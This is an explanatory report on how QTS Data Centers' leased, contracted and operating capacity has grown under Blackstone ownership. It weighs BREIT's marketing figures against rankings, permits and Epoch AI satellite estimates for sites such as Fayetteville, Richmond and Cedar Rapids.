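# QTS Data Centers' expansion for hyperscale and AI tenants since 2021

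## QTS before and after the Blackstone purchase, and how a data center company's size is measured

QTS Data Centers is an American company that builds data centers and rents them to other organizations. Chad Williams founded it in 2005 and led it for 20 years from Overland Park, Kansas. In August 2021, funds managed by Blackstone, an American investment firm, bought QTS for about $10 billion. One of those funds is Blackstone Real Estate Income Trust (BREIT), which sells shares in property to individuals. According to BREIT's marketing brochure *Behind the Deal* (2026), QTS's leased capacity, the megawatts (MW) of electrical power covered by signed leases, was 16 times as large in June 2026 as at the purchase. The significance of that growth depends on how large QTS was in 2021 and how much must still happen after a lease is signed before the building is working.

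### QTS in mid-2021

QTS, then called QTS Realty Trust, was a real estate investment trust (REIT). A REIT owns rental property and pays little or no corporate tax as long as it distributes its taxable income to shareholders. QTS's shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and Data Centre Magazine's profile *QTS Realty Trust* (2021) ranked it the smallest of the five major American data center REITs.

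On 31 March 2021, QTS had 28 properties in the United States, Canada and Europe, with 7.8 million square feet of buildings, according to its *10Q 2021Q1* (2021), a quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. QTS had more than 1,200 customers, including banks, health care companies, retailers, government agencies and internet companies. The largest customer brought in about 14% of monthly recurring revenue.

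Most of these customers used colocation, which means leasing space and power in a shared data center and bringing their own servers. A few were hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run computing at the largest scale and lease whole buildings or campuses. Inside Towers' *QTS Expands Data Center Capacity Ahead of Significant Demand* (2021) reported that new leases in early 2021 were split about evenly between the two businesses. QTS expected to sign two to four hyperscale leases of 5 MW or more that year, and an 8 MW lease anchored a new 42 MW development in Ashburn, Virginia. In October 2025, David Robey, by then one of QTS's two chief executives, said in Investment Reports' *David Robey and Tag Greason* (2025) that a 10 MW deal, once large, had become relatively small. He gave the example of a customer asking for 250 MW within six months.

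It is hard to say how many megawatts QTS had leased when Blackstone bought it. The company reported 1,051 MW of "available utility power", but this was the capacity of its installed grid connections and transformers, whether or not anyone rented the space they served. A data center in Manassas, Virginia, which QTS half owned, had 135 MW of utility power and earned $11.3 million a year in rent, while its main Atlanta building had 72 MW and earned $122.6 million.

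QTS measured leasing in square feet and reported that, at the end of 2020, customers leased 1.47 million of the 1.58 million square feet available to them. No company figure for leased megawatts at the time of the purchase appears to be public, and BREIT's growth chart gives the starting level only as "1x".

The nearest substitute is Bloomberg's July 2025 figure of 400 MW for QTS's capacity at the time of the acquisition, cited in Bisnow's *Blackstone Paid $3B To Buy Out CEO Of Data Center Arm QTS*. As a rough check, QTS's *2021 ESG Report* (2024) gives electricity consumption of 1.64 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 187 MW including cooling. Tenants seldom draw all the power they lease, and they draw none under leases that have not started, so 400 MW of leases is believable. But Bisnow did not specify whether "capacity" meant leased or built. The same Bloomberg figures imply growth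 of about 7.5 times by July 2025, while BREIT gives tenfold growth for June 2025, so the two probably measure different things.

### The sale and what it changed

QTS (2021) announced the sale on 7 June 2021. Shareholders would receive $78 a share in cash, 21% above the last closing price. The $10 billion total included QTS's debt and, according to a footnote in QTS's *Form 8-K* (2021), transaction costs and the capital spending expected before closing. The deal closed on 31 August 2021, about 15 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

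The buyers were Blackstone Infrastructure Partners, BREIT and Blackstone Property Partners, according to the closing announcement (Blackstone, 2021). BREIT paid $3.2 billion for 33% of QTS and held 35% by June 2026. Blackstone described the buyers as "perpetual capital vehicles", meaning funds with no deadline to sell their holdings and return investors' money. Its executives justified a long-term holding by saying that they expected the world's data to keep growing and that QTS would need heavy investment to serve that growth. They did not mention AI in either announcement. Nick Del Deo, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, commented on the sale in an article by Nareit (2021), the REIT trade association, saying that nothing about the structure of the industry was changing.

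Private ownership changed how QTS funded construction. A REIT that distributes its income keeps little to reinvest, and QTS planned to spend $800–900 million in 2021, well above its 2020 revenue of $539 million. It covered such gaps with loans, joint ventures and new shares. In its last quarterly results before the deal closed, QTS (2021) reported raising $490.9 million from share sales in the second quarter of 2021. After the sale, Blackstone's funds could invest directly. BREIT invested $5.7 billion in QTS developments in the first half of 2026, several times what QTS had planned to spend in all of 2021.

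QTS disclosed less after the purchase. As a listed company, it had published quarterly tables of floor space, utility power and rent for each main site, and had separately reported leases that customers had signed but not yet begun to pay for. It stopped publishing those reports when its listing ended. In its first sustainability report under Blackstone, QTS noted that some ratings groups would no longer score a private company. Much of what outsiders now learn about QTS's size comes from BREIT, which has to publish its own accounts but labels its QTS brochure "sales and advertising literature".

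Williams stepped down on 18 April 2025, and QTS (2025) named two of its executives, David Robey and Tag Greason, co-chief executives. Bisnow reported that Blackstone paid $3 billion for Williams's shares, and Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone’s AI Powerhouse Goes On Without Its $3 Billion Man* (2025) attributed his departure to differences of opinion that had built up over time.

### How a hyperscale project runs

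A project needs a large site and a utility that can supply it with power. Greason said QTS talks to the utility first, then acquires land, works with the local community and builds. Years before a campus opens, QTS signs an electric service agreement, the contract under which the utility will deliver power. BREIT says the wait for a new power application is five to seven years or more, so land with a power agreement has value even before it has a tenant.

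A hyperscaler's lease commits it to a number of megawatts for a long term. The initial terms run from 15 to 20 years for one group of finished QTS buildings, according to the credit rating agency KBRA (2026). In 2021, data center operators also commonly built empty shells before they had tenants, based on forecast demand, and fitted out parts of them as tenants signed, according to Inside Towers.

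The landlord supplies the building, the connection to the grid, backup generators and batteries, cooling, and links to fiber-optic routes. Some critical components take three years or more to arrive, so developers have to order them early.

Before handover to the tenant, engineers commission the power and cooling systems by testing them under load and checking that the backups take over when something fails. Rent starts when the lease commences, which can be long after it is signed and often happens in stages. On 30 June 2021, QTS had signed leases worth $89.5 million a year that had not yet commenced. It expected $35.9 million of that to start during 2021, $27.1 million in 2022 and the rest later.

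The tenant supplies the computers, including the AI chips, and decides what to run on them. It may use them for training, which builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit large amounts of data, or for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users' requests. A lease for 100 MW does not determine which of these the building will be used for, or whether it will be used for AI at all, because ordinary cloud computing needs the same shell and power.

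But AI has affected where QTS builds. Hyperscalers used to cluster their data centers in a few hubs, such as London and Santa Clara, to keep delays short and backups nearby. Greason said AI work depends less on those hubs, which has let QTS build in places such as Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

### One campus, several sizes

A hypothetical campus of three buildings, each able to supply 100 MW to a tenant's computers, has 300 MW of IT power. If cooling, lighting and electrical losses take another 75 MW, the campus needs 375 MW of total facility power from the utility. Power usage effectiveness is the ratio of total facility power to IT power, here 1.25. QTS's older contracts also separated the computers' electricity use from that of the supporting systems. In early 2021, about half of its recurring revenue came from tenants who paid for the metered electricity their own equipment used, plus an estimate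 for the systems supporting it.

| Date | Event | Land bank | Leased | Under construction | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Owner buys the land and applies for power | Whole site | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2022 | Utility agrees to deliver 375 MW, starting in 2026 | Whole site | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2024 | A hyperscaler leases all three buildings | None | 300 MW | 0 | 0 |
| January 2025 | Work is under way on all three | None | 300 MW | 300 MW | 0 |
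| July 2026 | First building passes its tests | None | 300 MW | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| July 2027 | Last building passes its tests | None | 300 MW | 0 | 300 MW |

For the first four years, the site is part of the land bank, which is land held for future campuses with no signed lease. The dollar value BREIT gives for QTS's land bank is an estimate of what it would cost to build there, and BREIT cautions that the projects may never be built.

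On the day the hyperscaler signs, the campus starts to count in two other measures. It adds 300 MW to leased capacity and its entire cost, perhaps $3.6 billion, to the committed development pipeline, which is the total cost of projects with signed leases. The full cost counts even if the owner hasn't poured any concrete yet. The campus's operational capacity, the megawatts that tenants can draw today, stays at zero for another two and a half years. In January 2025 the owner could therefore truthfully report 300 MW of growth from a campus with no computers running.

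Before the sale, QTS used a stricter measure, counting floor space as occupied only once billing had begun. By that measure, this campus would have added nothing until July 2026 at the earliest. BREIT counts megawatts as leased once a lease is signed, and warns that the leases may not commence on their expected terms, or at all. The "run-rate revenue" in an earlier online version of BREIT's *Behind the Deal* also includes rent from signed leases that had not yet commenced, according to its notes.

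Even the operational figure is the maximum power tenants can draw, which may be more than they use. A tenant that receives a 100 MW building may take months to install its servers and draw only 30 MW in the meantime. Megawatts also do not measure computing capacity, which analysts express in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same 100 MW building can hold far more H100-equivalents after its tenant replaces the hardware, while the landlord's megawatt figures stay the same.

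## Company-wide growth figures and rankings against competitors

Compared with when Blackstone bought QTS, the company's leased capacity was 7 times as large in mid-2024, 10 times as large in mid-2025 and 16 times as large in mid-2026, according to BREIT's chart.

### The rate of growth

Leased capacity rose sevenfold in the first two years and ten months, nearly doubling each year on average. It then grew by 43% in the year to June 2025 and by 60% in the year to June 2026.

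QTS has added more leased capacity each year since August 2021. It added about twice its August 2021 total each year until mid-2024, three times that total in the next year and six times in the year after that. BREIT also notes that QTS leased more in the twelve months to June 2026 than in any earlier twelve-month period.

BREIT gives only whole numbers, so "7x" could mean anything from 6.5 to 7.5. With similar rounding in the other figures, growth could have been anywhere from 27% to 62% in the year to June 2025 and from 48% to 74% in the year to June 2026. Because these ranges overlap, the percentage growth rate may not have risen. But however the figures were rounded, QTS added more in absolute terms in the second year, at least 5x the baseline compared with at most 4x in the first.

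As of June 2026, QTS had added nine of its 16 leased units since mid-2024, so more than half of its leased capacity came from leases less than about two years old.

QTS's growth began before the AI boom. The company signed more megawatts of leases in 2022 than in any earlier year, according to its *2022 Sustainability Report* (2024), and ChatGPT came out only that November. BREIT credited the later growth to AI in the notes to an earlier online version of *Behind the Deal*, which measured "demand growth from AI" by comparing QTS's total leasing in the year to September 2024 with that in 2022. This crude method counts every additional megawatt as AI demand, including any that tenants wanted for ordinary cloud computing.

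### From multiples to gigawatts

BREIT doesn't publish the megawatts behind its multiples, but QTS has occasionally given a total. QTS's *Our timeline* web page dates "2GW+ under contract" to 2023, and in a press release of 30 July 2024, QTS (2024) still reported over two gigawatts under customer contract. In early 2026, CommercialSearch's *Blackstone’s QTS Eyes $2.1B for Data Center Trio* gave QTS's power capacity as more than 3 GW, without specifying whether this was leased or built. The newest figure, from QTS's *2025 Sustainability Report* (2026), published in August 2026, is more than 4.8 GW of critical power capacity (roughly the same as IT power) under customer contract.

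The sustainability report covers 2025 but came out eight months after the year ended, so the date of the 4.8 GW figure is unclear. Whether these totals are consistent with BREIT's multiples depends on that date.

- **If it is a mid-2026 figure,** dividing by 16 gives 300 MW at the purchase. The 7x and 10x points would then be 2.1 GW and 3.0 GW, close to the totals of "over two" and "more than 3".
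- **If it is an end-of-2025 figure,** the multiple was somewhere between 10x and 16x. The midpoint, 13x, gives about 370 MW at the purchase and 5.9 GW in June 2026.

The emissions data in the same report slightly support the earlier date. QTS emitted 26,110 metric tons of greenhouse gases in 2025 by one standard measure, or 5.4 tons per megawatt under contract. Dividing the emissions by that rate gives about 4,800 MW, so QTS used this total in its accounts for 2025. A higher starting point also fits the timeline better. If QTS had more than 2 GW under contract in 2023 and only 2.1 GW in mid-2024, it would have leased very little in between.

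The two sets of figures are consistent if QTS had leased roughly 300 to 370 MW when it was purchased, somewhat below Bloomberg's figure of 400 MW for its capacity at the time. QTS would then have added about 1.8 to 2.2 GW of leases in the year to June 2026.

QTS's electricity use has grown much more slowly than its leases. In 2025 it used 4.3 times as much electricity as in 2021, while its leased capacity had grown at least tenfold. The company reports using 7.04 million megawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 800 MW. At its average power usage effectiveness of 1.38, about 580 MW of that went to the computers, equal to 12% of its 4.8 GW of leased capacity.

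Some of this difference comes from unfinished buildings, and some from tenants that have not filled their buildings. QTS reports that energy consumption rose 73% like-for-like during 2025, which suggests that tenants were installing a lot of equipment in existing space. An annual average also understates their power use by December.

### The development pipeline and the land bank

QTS's committed development pipeline rose from about $1 billion at the purchase to more than $30 billion in June 2026. BREIT's warning that leases may not begin applies to this figure too.

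Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, equated 6 GW of new leases with about $100 billion of data center spending, or roughly $17 million per megawatt, in a talk summarized in Podcast Digest's *How Blackstone Is Thinking About IPOs, Hard Assets & AI Investing* (2026). The chips would cost another $200 billion. At $17 million per megawatt, the $30 billion pipeline would come to about 1.8 GW. It may contain more than that, because projects that QTS priced a few years ago probably cost less per megawatt.

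The land bank is far more speculative because its campuses may never be built. BREIT puts it at about 10,000 acres, with an estimated "potential pipeline" of $120 billion. At Gray's price, that would be about 7 GW, more than QTS has ever leased in total. BREIT also warns that Blackstone could give future land bank opportunities to its other funds, in which case neither QTS nor BREIT would benefit even if the campuses were built.

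### Totals that belong to Blackstone

Gray forecast 6 GW of leasing in 2026 across all of Blackstone's data center businesses. QTS probably added about a third as much in the year to June 2026, although the two periods only partly overlap.

Blackstone's $185 billion data center platform is much broader than QTS. Blackstone's chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, gave this total with the company's second-quarter results, according to Commercial Observer's *Blackstone Reports Record AUM, Strong Earnings Powered by Data Centers, AI* (2026). The total was $130 billion at the start of the year. Blackstone also has data center investments in Europe and Asia, and Zander (2026) reported in *Blackstone scales data center platform* that the total includes facilities under construction. She also reported that Blackstone expected to lease more than three times as much capacity across the whole platform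 in 2026 as in any previous year.

QTS is still a large part of Blackstone's results. Michael Chae, Blackstone's chief financial officer, named it as the main source of gains in infrastructure and commercial real estate in the second quarter and cited its "continued extraordinary leasing momentum".

### "The largest and fastest growing data center company in the world"

The cover of BREIT's brochure describes QTS as "largest" and "fastest-growing". A note below defines both terms, as of 31 March 2026. "Largest" refers to leased megawatts, and "fastest-growing" refers to leased megawatts added since the fourth quarter of 2019, compared with "a peer set of the largest data center companies in the world".

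A ranking by leased megawatts compares only landlords. It excludes the companies that run the most computing, such as Amazon and Meta, because they build data centers for themselves and owner-occupied buildings have no leases.

Measuring growth in megawatts added favors companies that are already large. If one landlord grows from 400 MW to 4,400 MW and another from 20 MW to 2,000 MW, the first ranks higher, even though it grew elevenfold and the second grew a hundredfold. The smaller company might not qualify for a peer set of the largest companies, and BREIT does not name the members. The comparison also covers more than six years, starting almost two years before Blackstone bought QTS, so a competitor could have leased more than QTS in the past year and still rank below it.

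BREIT cites Blackstone's proprietary data and datacenterHawk, a firm that tracks the data center market. BREIT offers copies of the source material on request, but Blackstone does not guarantee that its proprietary data are accurate or complete.

BREIT also has an interest in QTS ranking first, because it sells its shares at a price based on the estimated value of its property. QTS made up 26.1% of that property by value in June 2026, up from 12.3% at the end of 2024. But BREIT used the same definitions in the earlier version of its ranking, with data from September 2024, so it has not changed them to keep QTS in first place.

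The claim that QTS is the largest is plausible. BREIT puts new leasing in the United States at 13.4 GW for 2025, based on data available that September. If QTS's additions came evenly through each year, it leased about 1.4 to 1.7 GW in 2025, equal to roughly a tenth of the national total. Some of those leases may be in Europe, so its American share could be lower. But no public ranking lists competitors by name with their leased megawatts, so outsiders can't check whether QTS is the largest.

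### Rankings by other measures

ABI Research's *Top 25 Largest Data Center Companies in the U.S* (2026) ranks companies by active IT capacity in 2025, which is close to operational capacity. QTS ranks fifth, with 811 MW in 33 data centers, or 4.7% of the national total of 17.2 GW. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft hold the top three places. Among companies that mainly rent space to others, QTS is second to Equinix, which has 995 MW in 91 data centers. QTS's data centers average about 25 MW each, compared with 11 MW for Equinix and 8 MW for Digital Realty, which ranks sixth.

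ABI's numbers warrant some caution because its article says Amazon added 3.8 GW in 2025, while its table lists only 2.3 GW for Amazon in the entire country. The 3.8 GW figure may be worldwide or include power for cooling, but ABI doesn't explain the difference.

ABI's figure for QTS also looks low. Cleanview's *Data centers in Georgia* (2026), a tracker built from permits and satellite images, lists two QTS campuses there with 591 MW and 443 MW of power capacity in operation in November 2026. These figures include cooling, and at QTS's average efficiency they would leave about 750 MW for computers, nearly as much as ABI's national total for QTS a year earlier. Some of those buildings may have opened in 2026. But QTS's electricity use in 2025 implies an average computer load of about 70% of ABI's capacity figure, which is high for a company whose tenants were still moving in.

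QTS ranks lower among developers of new projects. MSCI's *Capital Trends* (2026) places it eighth of 15 by the IT power of American projects that developers planned or initiated in 2025. The ranking counts plans as well as construction, and second place goes to Fermi America, which plans an 11 GW campus in Amarillo, Texas. Projects from before 2025 don't count, so a company that spent the year building campuses it had announced earlier would rank low.

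Other rankings count sites. *Mapping Out America's AI Data Center Boom* (The Energy Mag, 2026), which uses data from Datacenter.fyi, lists 479 American data centers for Amazon, 221 for CyrusOne and 186 for QTS. The QTS figure is more than five times ABI's count. QTS itself reports 58 assets and, separately, more than 90 data centers "in operation or under development", up from more than 75 in its *2024 Sustainability Report* (2025). Cleanview explains that some directories count a facility even if it occupies only a room or two, so one building can appear several times.

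Construction Dive (2026) used Cleanview's data to rank developers by the number of projects they had planned in March 2026. Microsoft and Amazon led, and Google and Stack Infrastructure were also planning scores of projects. This count gives a small building the same weight as a large one. Between March and August, the number of operating projects in the database rose by 124% and planned ones by 203%. Developers cannot have more than doubled the country's working data centers in five months, so much of the increase probably came from Cleanview adding existing sites.

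| Measure | Date | QTS | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leased megawatts, worldwide | March 2026 | First; total not given | Peer set not named | BREIT |
| Megawatts under customer contract, worldwide | End of 2025 or mid-2026 | More than 4,800 MW | None given | QTS |
| Active IT capacity, US | 2025 | 811 MW, fifth | Amazon 2,300 MW; Meta 1,500 MW; Microsoft 1,200 MW; Equinix 995 MW; Digital Realty 686 MW | ABI Research |
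| Operating power capacity of single campuses, Georgia | November 2026 | 591 MW and 443 MW, first and second | Meta 384 MW; Google 326 MW | Cleanview |
| IT power of projects planned or initiated that year, US | 2025 | Eighth | Amazon first; Fermi America second | MSCI |
| Number of data centers, US | April 2026 | 186, third | Amazon 479; CyrusOne 221; Digital Realty 170; Equinix 129 | The Energy Mag |

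QTS can be first by leases and fifth by operating capacity because it leases whole buildings and campuses long before they start operating. In the hypothetical campus described earlier, two and a half years passed between the lease and the first working building. More than half of QTS's leased capacity in June 2026 came from leases less than two and a half years old. ABI describes Equinix's sites as hubs where companies, cloud providers and networks connect to one another. Those connections require a running building, so Equinix's leased capacity probably stays much closer to its operating capacity. If QTS completes its projects, it should rise in ABI's ranking over the next few years, though competitors are building too.

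### What a fair comparison of construction would need

Digital Realty, a listed company, publishes its capacity under construction, which QTS does not. It had 1.2 GW under construction in early 2026, over 50% more than a quarter earlier, and had leased 61% of it, or about 730 MW, according to AlphaStreet's *Digital Realty Trust Inc DLR Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). QTS's committed pipeline, all of which has tenants, is probably at least 1.8 GW by the conversion above, more than twice Digital Realty's leased amount. But work on some QTS projects may not have started, so the difference in leased capacity under construction may be smaller.

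A fair comparison would count the IT megawatts in buildings where physical work had begun, on the same date and in the same countries. It would separate leased space from space being built before a tenant has signed, and treat joint ventures consistently. Digital Realty's backlog of signed leases is $1.8 billion in total but $1 billion counting only its own share, while BREIT reports all of QTS's figures at 100% ownership.

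Buildings that hyperscalers construct for themselves should be counted separately, because including them would make a landlord's share of the market look much smaller. MSCI excludes them from its count of more than 12 GW of American construction starts in 2025, but its ranking of developers includes Amazon and Meta.

Cleanview's records come closest to meeting these requirements. They list the power and IT capacity of each building and count a building as under construction only once work has started on the site. Cleanview publishes some campus totals for free and sells the exact figures for every building.

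## What satellite images and permits show at individual campuses

QTS's published list of campuses is too coarse to show how much of the company's leased capacity is running. In July 2026, QTS's *All Locations* gave a capacity in megawatts for 23 sites. It marked 18 more as "In Development", including Cedar Rapids, Iowa; Fayetteville, Georgia; and Cambois, England. Seven places were "In Consideration": Blakely, Georgia; Clinton, Iowa; Howard County, Texas; Salem Township, Pennsylvania; Calatorao, Spain; Forssa, Finland; and Vimercate, Italy. QTS's *U.S. Data Center Locations* added Hall County, Texas, to the sites in development.

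The label "In Development" covers campuses at very different stages. QTS gives no acreage or megawatts for Cambois, so the label doesn't show whether QTS has started building or found a tenant there. Van Wert, Ohio, became publicly known as a QTS project only in May 2026, when The VW Independent's *Van Wert data center end user named* (2026) reported plans for a 500 MW data center. Fayetteville has the same label, although four of its buildings were already running by July.

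### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Directories based on permits and company announcements vary in accuracy, so satellite images provide an independent check, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its *Methodology* describes how it finds sites, dates their construction and estimates their power.

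Seen from above, an AI data center differs from a warehouse in having large cooling units with fans, rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch compares images over time to determine when land was cleared, roofs were built and equipment was installed.

Computers turn electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use. Epoch counts the cooling units and their fans, then estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. It calculates:

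IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch saw seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit.

Air quality permits give the number and size of the backup generators. Developers often, but not always, install enough to carry the full load. When Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the power each chip's server draws and adds 14% for other computing equipment. This method is more reliable, but chip counts are rarely public, so Epoch usually has to estimate chips from power, inferring the type of chip from the likely owner and the opening date. Its figures for H100-equivalents are therefore less certain than its megawatt figures.

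Epoch says its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 600 MW, that means a range of roughly 430 to 840 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It corrected the figure because a building of that size could not use so much power.

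### Fayetteville and Richmond, where buildings are running

QTS built the Fayetteville data center for Microsoft, which calls it Fairwater Atlanta. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, crews began clearing the land in April 2023. The first two buildings were operational by October 2025, with 321 MW of IT power. Two more followed by June 2026, bringing the total to 636 MW and computing capacity equivalent to about 769,000 H100 GPUs.

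Cleanview's figure for the same campus is lower, at 591 MW including cooling. Epoch's 636 MW excludes cooling. Adding it at the ratio Epoch normally uses for hyperscalers would bring the total to about 760 MW, 29% above Cleanview's figure. That difference is within Epoch's margin of error, but the true IT power could well be closer to 500 MW.

Two more buildings were under construction in May 2026, and Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will occupy them. QTS plans up to 13 buildings on the campus and expects major construction to last another three to five years, according to The Citizen's *Behind Fayette’s QTS Water Controversy*.

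QTS also has three operating sites in Sandston, near Richmond, Virginia:

- **Richmond 1** has 238 MW in five buildings. Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 1* dates the first, a refitted older building, to January 2024 and the fifth to November 2025.
- **Richmond 2** has 180 MW. Two buildings looked finished in January 2024, but Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 2* didn't count them until February 2025, when their substation looked complete and their car parks were fuller.
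- **Richmond 3** had 144 MW by May 2026, and Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 3* projects 240 MW in early 2027.

Together they have 562 MW now and should have 658 MW when finished. But the latest high-resolution images date from February 2026, when Epoch considered only 430 MW operational. It added the other 132 MW in May because the buildings had looked about three months from completion. Epoch also used QTS's fact sheets and environmental permits for these sites, so its figure for Richmond 1 does not independently confirm the "240 MW+" on QTS's list.

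### Cedar Rapids and Eagle Mountain, where none are running yet

At Cedar Rapids, crews began clearing land in January 2025. By 23 October 2026, three buildings looked complete from outside and had all their chillers, according to Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids*. The many cars and trucks parked beside them suggested that engineers were still testing the systems, so Epoch counted no operational capacity. It projects 448 MW by the end of 2026 and 1,133 MW in November 2027, when four more buildings should be ready. Both dates rely partly on what a QTS spokesperson told local news in July 2025.

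A QTS shell company asked for 616 MW of grid power, which fits the first three buildings and their cooling. The whole campus would need more than twice as much, so the second phase depends on power beyond this request.

Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain* describes a smaller campus in Utah. In May 2026, its first building had a roof but no chillers. Epoch projects 203 MW by the end of 2026 and 304 MW in mid-2027, based on how long similar QTS campuses took to build.

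| Site | Latest IT power | Projected IT power | H100-equivalents now | Evidence on the AI user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta, Fayetteville | 636 MW | 636 MW | 769,000 | Microsoft disclosed; OpenAI likely |
| Richmond 1 | 238 MW | 238 MW | 243,000 | Unknown |
| Richmond 2 | 180 MW | 180 MW | 183,000 | Unknown |
| Richmond 3 | 144 MW | 240 MW, early 2027 | 175,000 | Unknown |
| xAI cluster, Atlanta | 17 MW | 17 MW | 11,000 | xAI disclosed |
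| Cedar Rapids | 0 | 1,133 MW, late 2027 | 0 | Meta speculative |
| Eagle Mountain | 0 | 304 MW, mid-2027 | 0 | Meta speculative |

The operating sites in the table add up to about 1.2 GW, a quarter of the 4.8 GW that QTS reports under contract. QTS's operating total is higher, because Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. If the remaining buildings open as projected, these sites will have about 2.7 GW by the end of 2027.

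Epoch's dates give another reason to doubt ABI Research's figure of 811 MW for all of QTS's American data centers in 2025. The sites in this table alone had about 720 MW by the end of that year, which would leave about 90 MW for all the others.

### Why the cost of Cedar Rapids ranges from $10 billion to $42.9 billion

QTS (2025) announced plans to invest $10 billion in the seven buildings at Cedar Rapids. Epoch estimates the capital cost at $42.9 billion. Most of the difference is the cost of the tenant's computers, which QTS doesn't buy.

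Epoch assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. At 1,133 MW, servers and networks would cost about $29.5 billion and everything else $13.6 billion. Servers and networks therefore account for about nine-tenths of the $33 billion gap.

The remaining $3.6 billion may come from Epoch's use of one average price for every site. QTS's figure could also be too low for a campus of this size. At the $17 million per megawatt implied by Jon Gray's figures, the buildings would cost about $19 billion.

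The city's agreements with QTS list much smaller sums. In January 2025, QTS agreed to invest at least $750 million and would receive a $529 million tax rebate (Baranowski, 2025, *Cedar Rapids City Council approves data center agreement*). An amended agreement that December raised the anticipated investment to $1.75 billion and allowed up to seven phases (Nieland, 2025, *Cedar Rapids City Council OKs amended QTS development agreement*). QTS had already announced $10 billion by then, so the agreement probably counts only part of the project.

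### How the sites compare with the largest AI data centers

Fairwater Atlanta is the fifth-largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks, by both IT power and computing capacity. The four with more power are Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 MW), Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic (1,037 MW), OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW), and Meta's Prometheus (676 MW). The QTS sites in the table account for about 8% of the 15.7 GW at the 99 data centers Epoch covers.

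The Cedar Rapids campus would rank second today at its planned 1,133 MW, but competing sites will have grown by the time it is finished. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists five sites with planned capacities of 1,531 to 2,263 MW, the largest being Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Most should be complete in 2028.

These rankings are incomplete. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

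### How much is known about the tenants' use of AI

The clearest evidence of AI use comes from one of the smallest sites. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceXAI, shares a QTS building in Atlanta with other tenants and has a 17 MW cluster there. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* cites a January 2024 county bond document that describes a $700 million investment in "AI training hardware". Later documents list about 12,400 Nvidia chips.

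AI use at Fayetteville is also well established, because Microsoft is the known tenant and disclosures show that the site contains Nvidia's GB200 AI chips. Epoch considers it likely that OpenAI trains models there.

Evidence for the other sites is much weaker. Epoch calls Meta's role at Cedar Rapids and Eagle Mountain "speculative", and QTS mentioned AI but named no tenant when it announced the Cedar Rapids campus. Epoch classifies the three Richmond sites as AI data centers without knowing who owns the chips. Its estimate of about 600,000 H100-equivalents at those sites would be too high if tenants used some of the space for ordinary cloud computing. Cleanview avoids this problem by not labeling any campus as AI.

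About 650 MW of the 1.2 GW now operating at these sites has a disclosed AI tenant, and the other 560 MW or so has no publicly known AI tenant.

It is even harder to tell training from inference. The same chips can do both, and the building, chillers and substation look the same from above either way. A tenant can also switch between the two without construction, run both at once or divide a site among several users. Contracts between AI companies and the hyperscalers that rent them computers are often secret. Even the xAI document shows only what the company planned to do with the hardware in 2024.

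### Digital Gateway, a campus that QTS abandoned

QTS's largest known failure was the Prince William Digital Gateway in northern Virginia, which it planned with fellow developer Compass Datacenters. The full plan had 37 data centers with more than 22 million square feet on about 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026). W.Media's *QTS walks away from 2,100-acre Digital Gateway project in Northern Virgina* (2026) put the project's maximum capacity at 5 GW and its cost at about $100 billion. QTS's part covered more than 800 acres, according to CRE Daily's *QTS Walks Away From Virginia’s Digital Gateway*.

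The county's Board of Supervisors began changing its land-use plan to allow data centers in July 2021 and adopted the change in November 2022, according to Potomac Local (2026). In December 2023, it narrowly approved the rezoning after a 27-hour public hearing.

The land lies beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of Civil War battles. The American Battlefield Trust, which works to preserve such sites, objected to industrial development there. In the trust's *It is Time for the County To Drop Out of This Lawsuit*, president David Duncan also accused an outgoing board of rushing the approval through against "overwhelming local opposition". The trust, a local homeowners' association and other residents sued.

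In August 2025, Judge Kimberly Irving voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearing. The law required at least six days between newspaper notices, and the county had published them closer together. The Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the ruling on 31 March 2026. Neither ruling depended on whether the data centers would harm the battlefield or the neighbors.

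The county and Compass then gave up, and QTS appealed alone to the Virginia Supreme Court. On 2 July 2026, it withdrew that appeal and ended the project. QTS said the campus would have brought tens of billions of dollars in investment and thousands of long-term jobs, according to Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026). More than a hundred landowners had made agreements tied to the development, and The Next Web's *Blackstone’s QTS terminates its Digital Gateway data centre project in Virginia* (2026) reported that the future of their land was unclear.

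The withdrawal probably didn't reduce QTS's leased capacity, because a campus without valid zoning is more likely to be in the land bank than to be leased. BREIT's land bank figure dates from 30 June, two days before the withdrawal, so it may still include this site.

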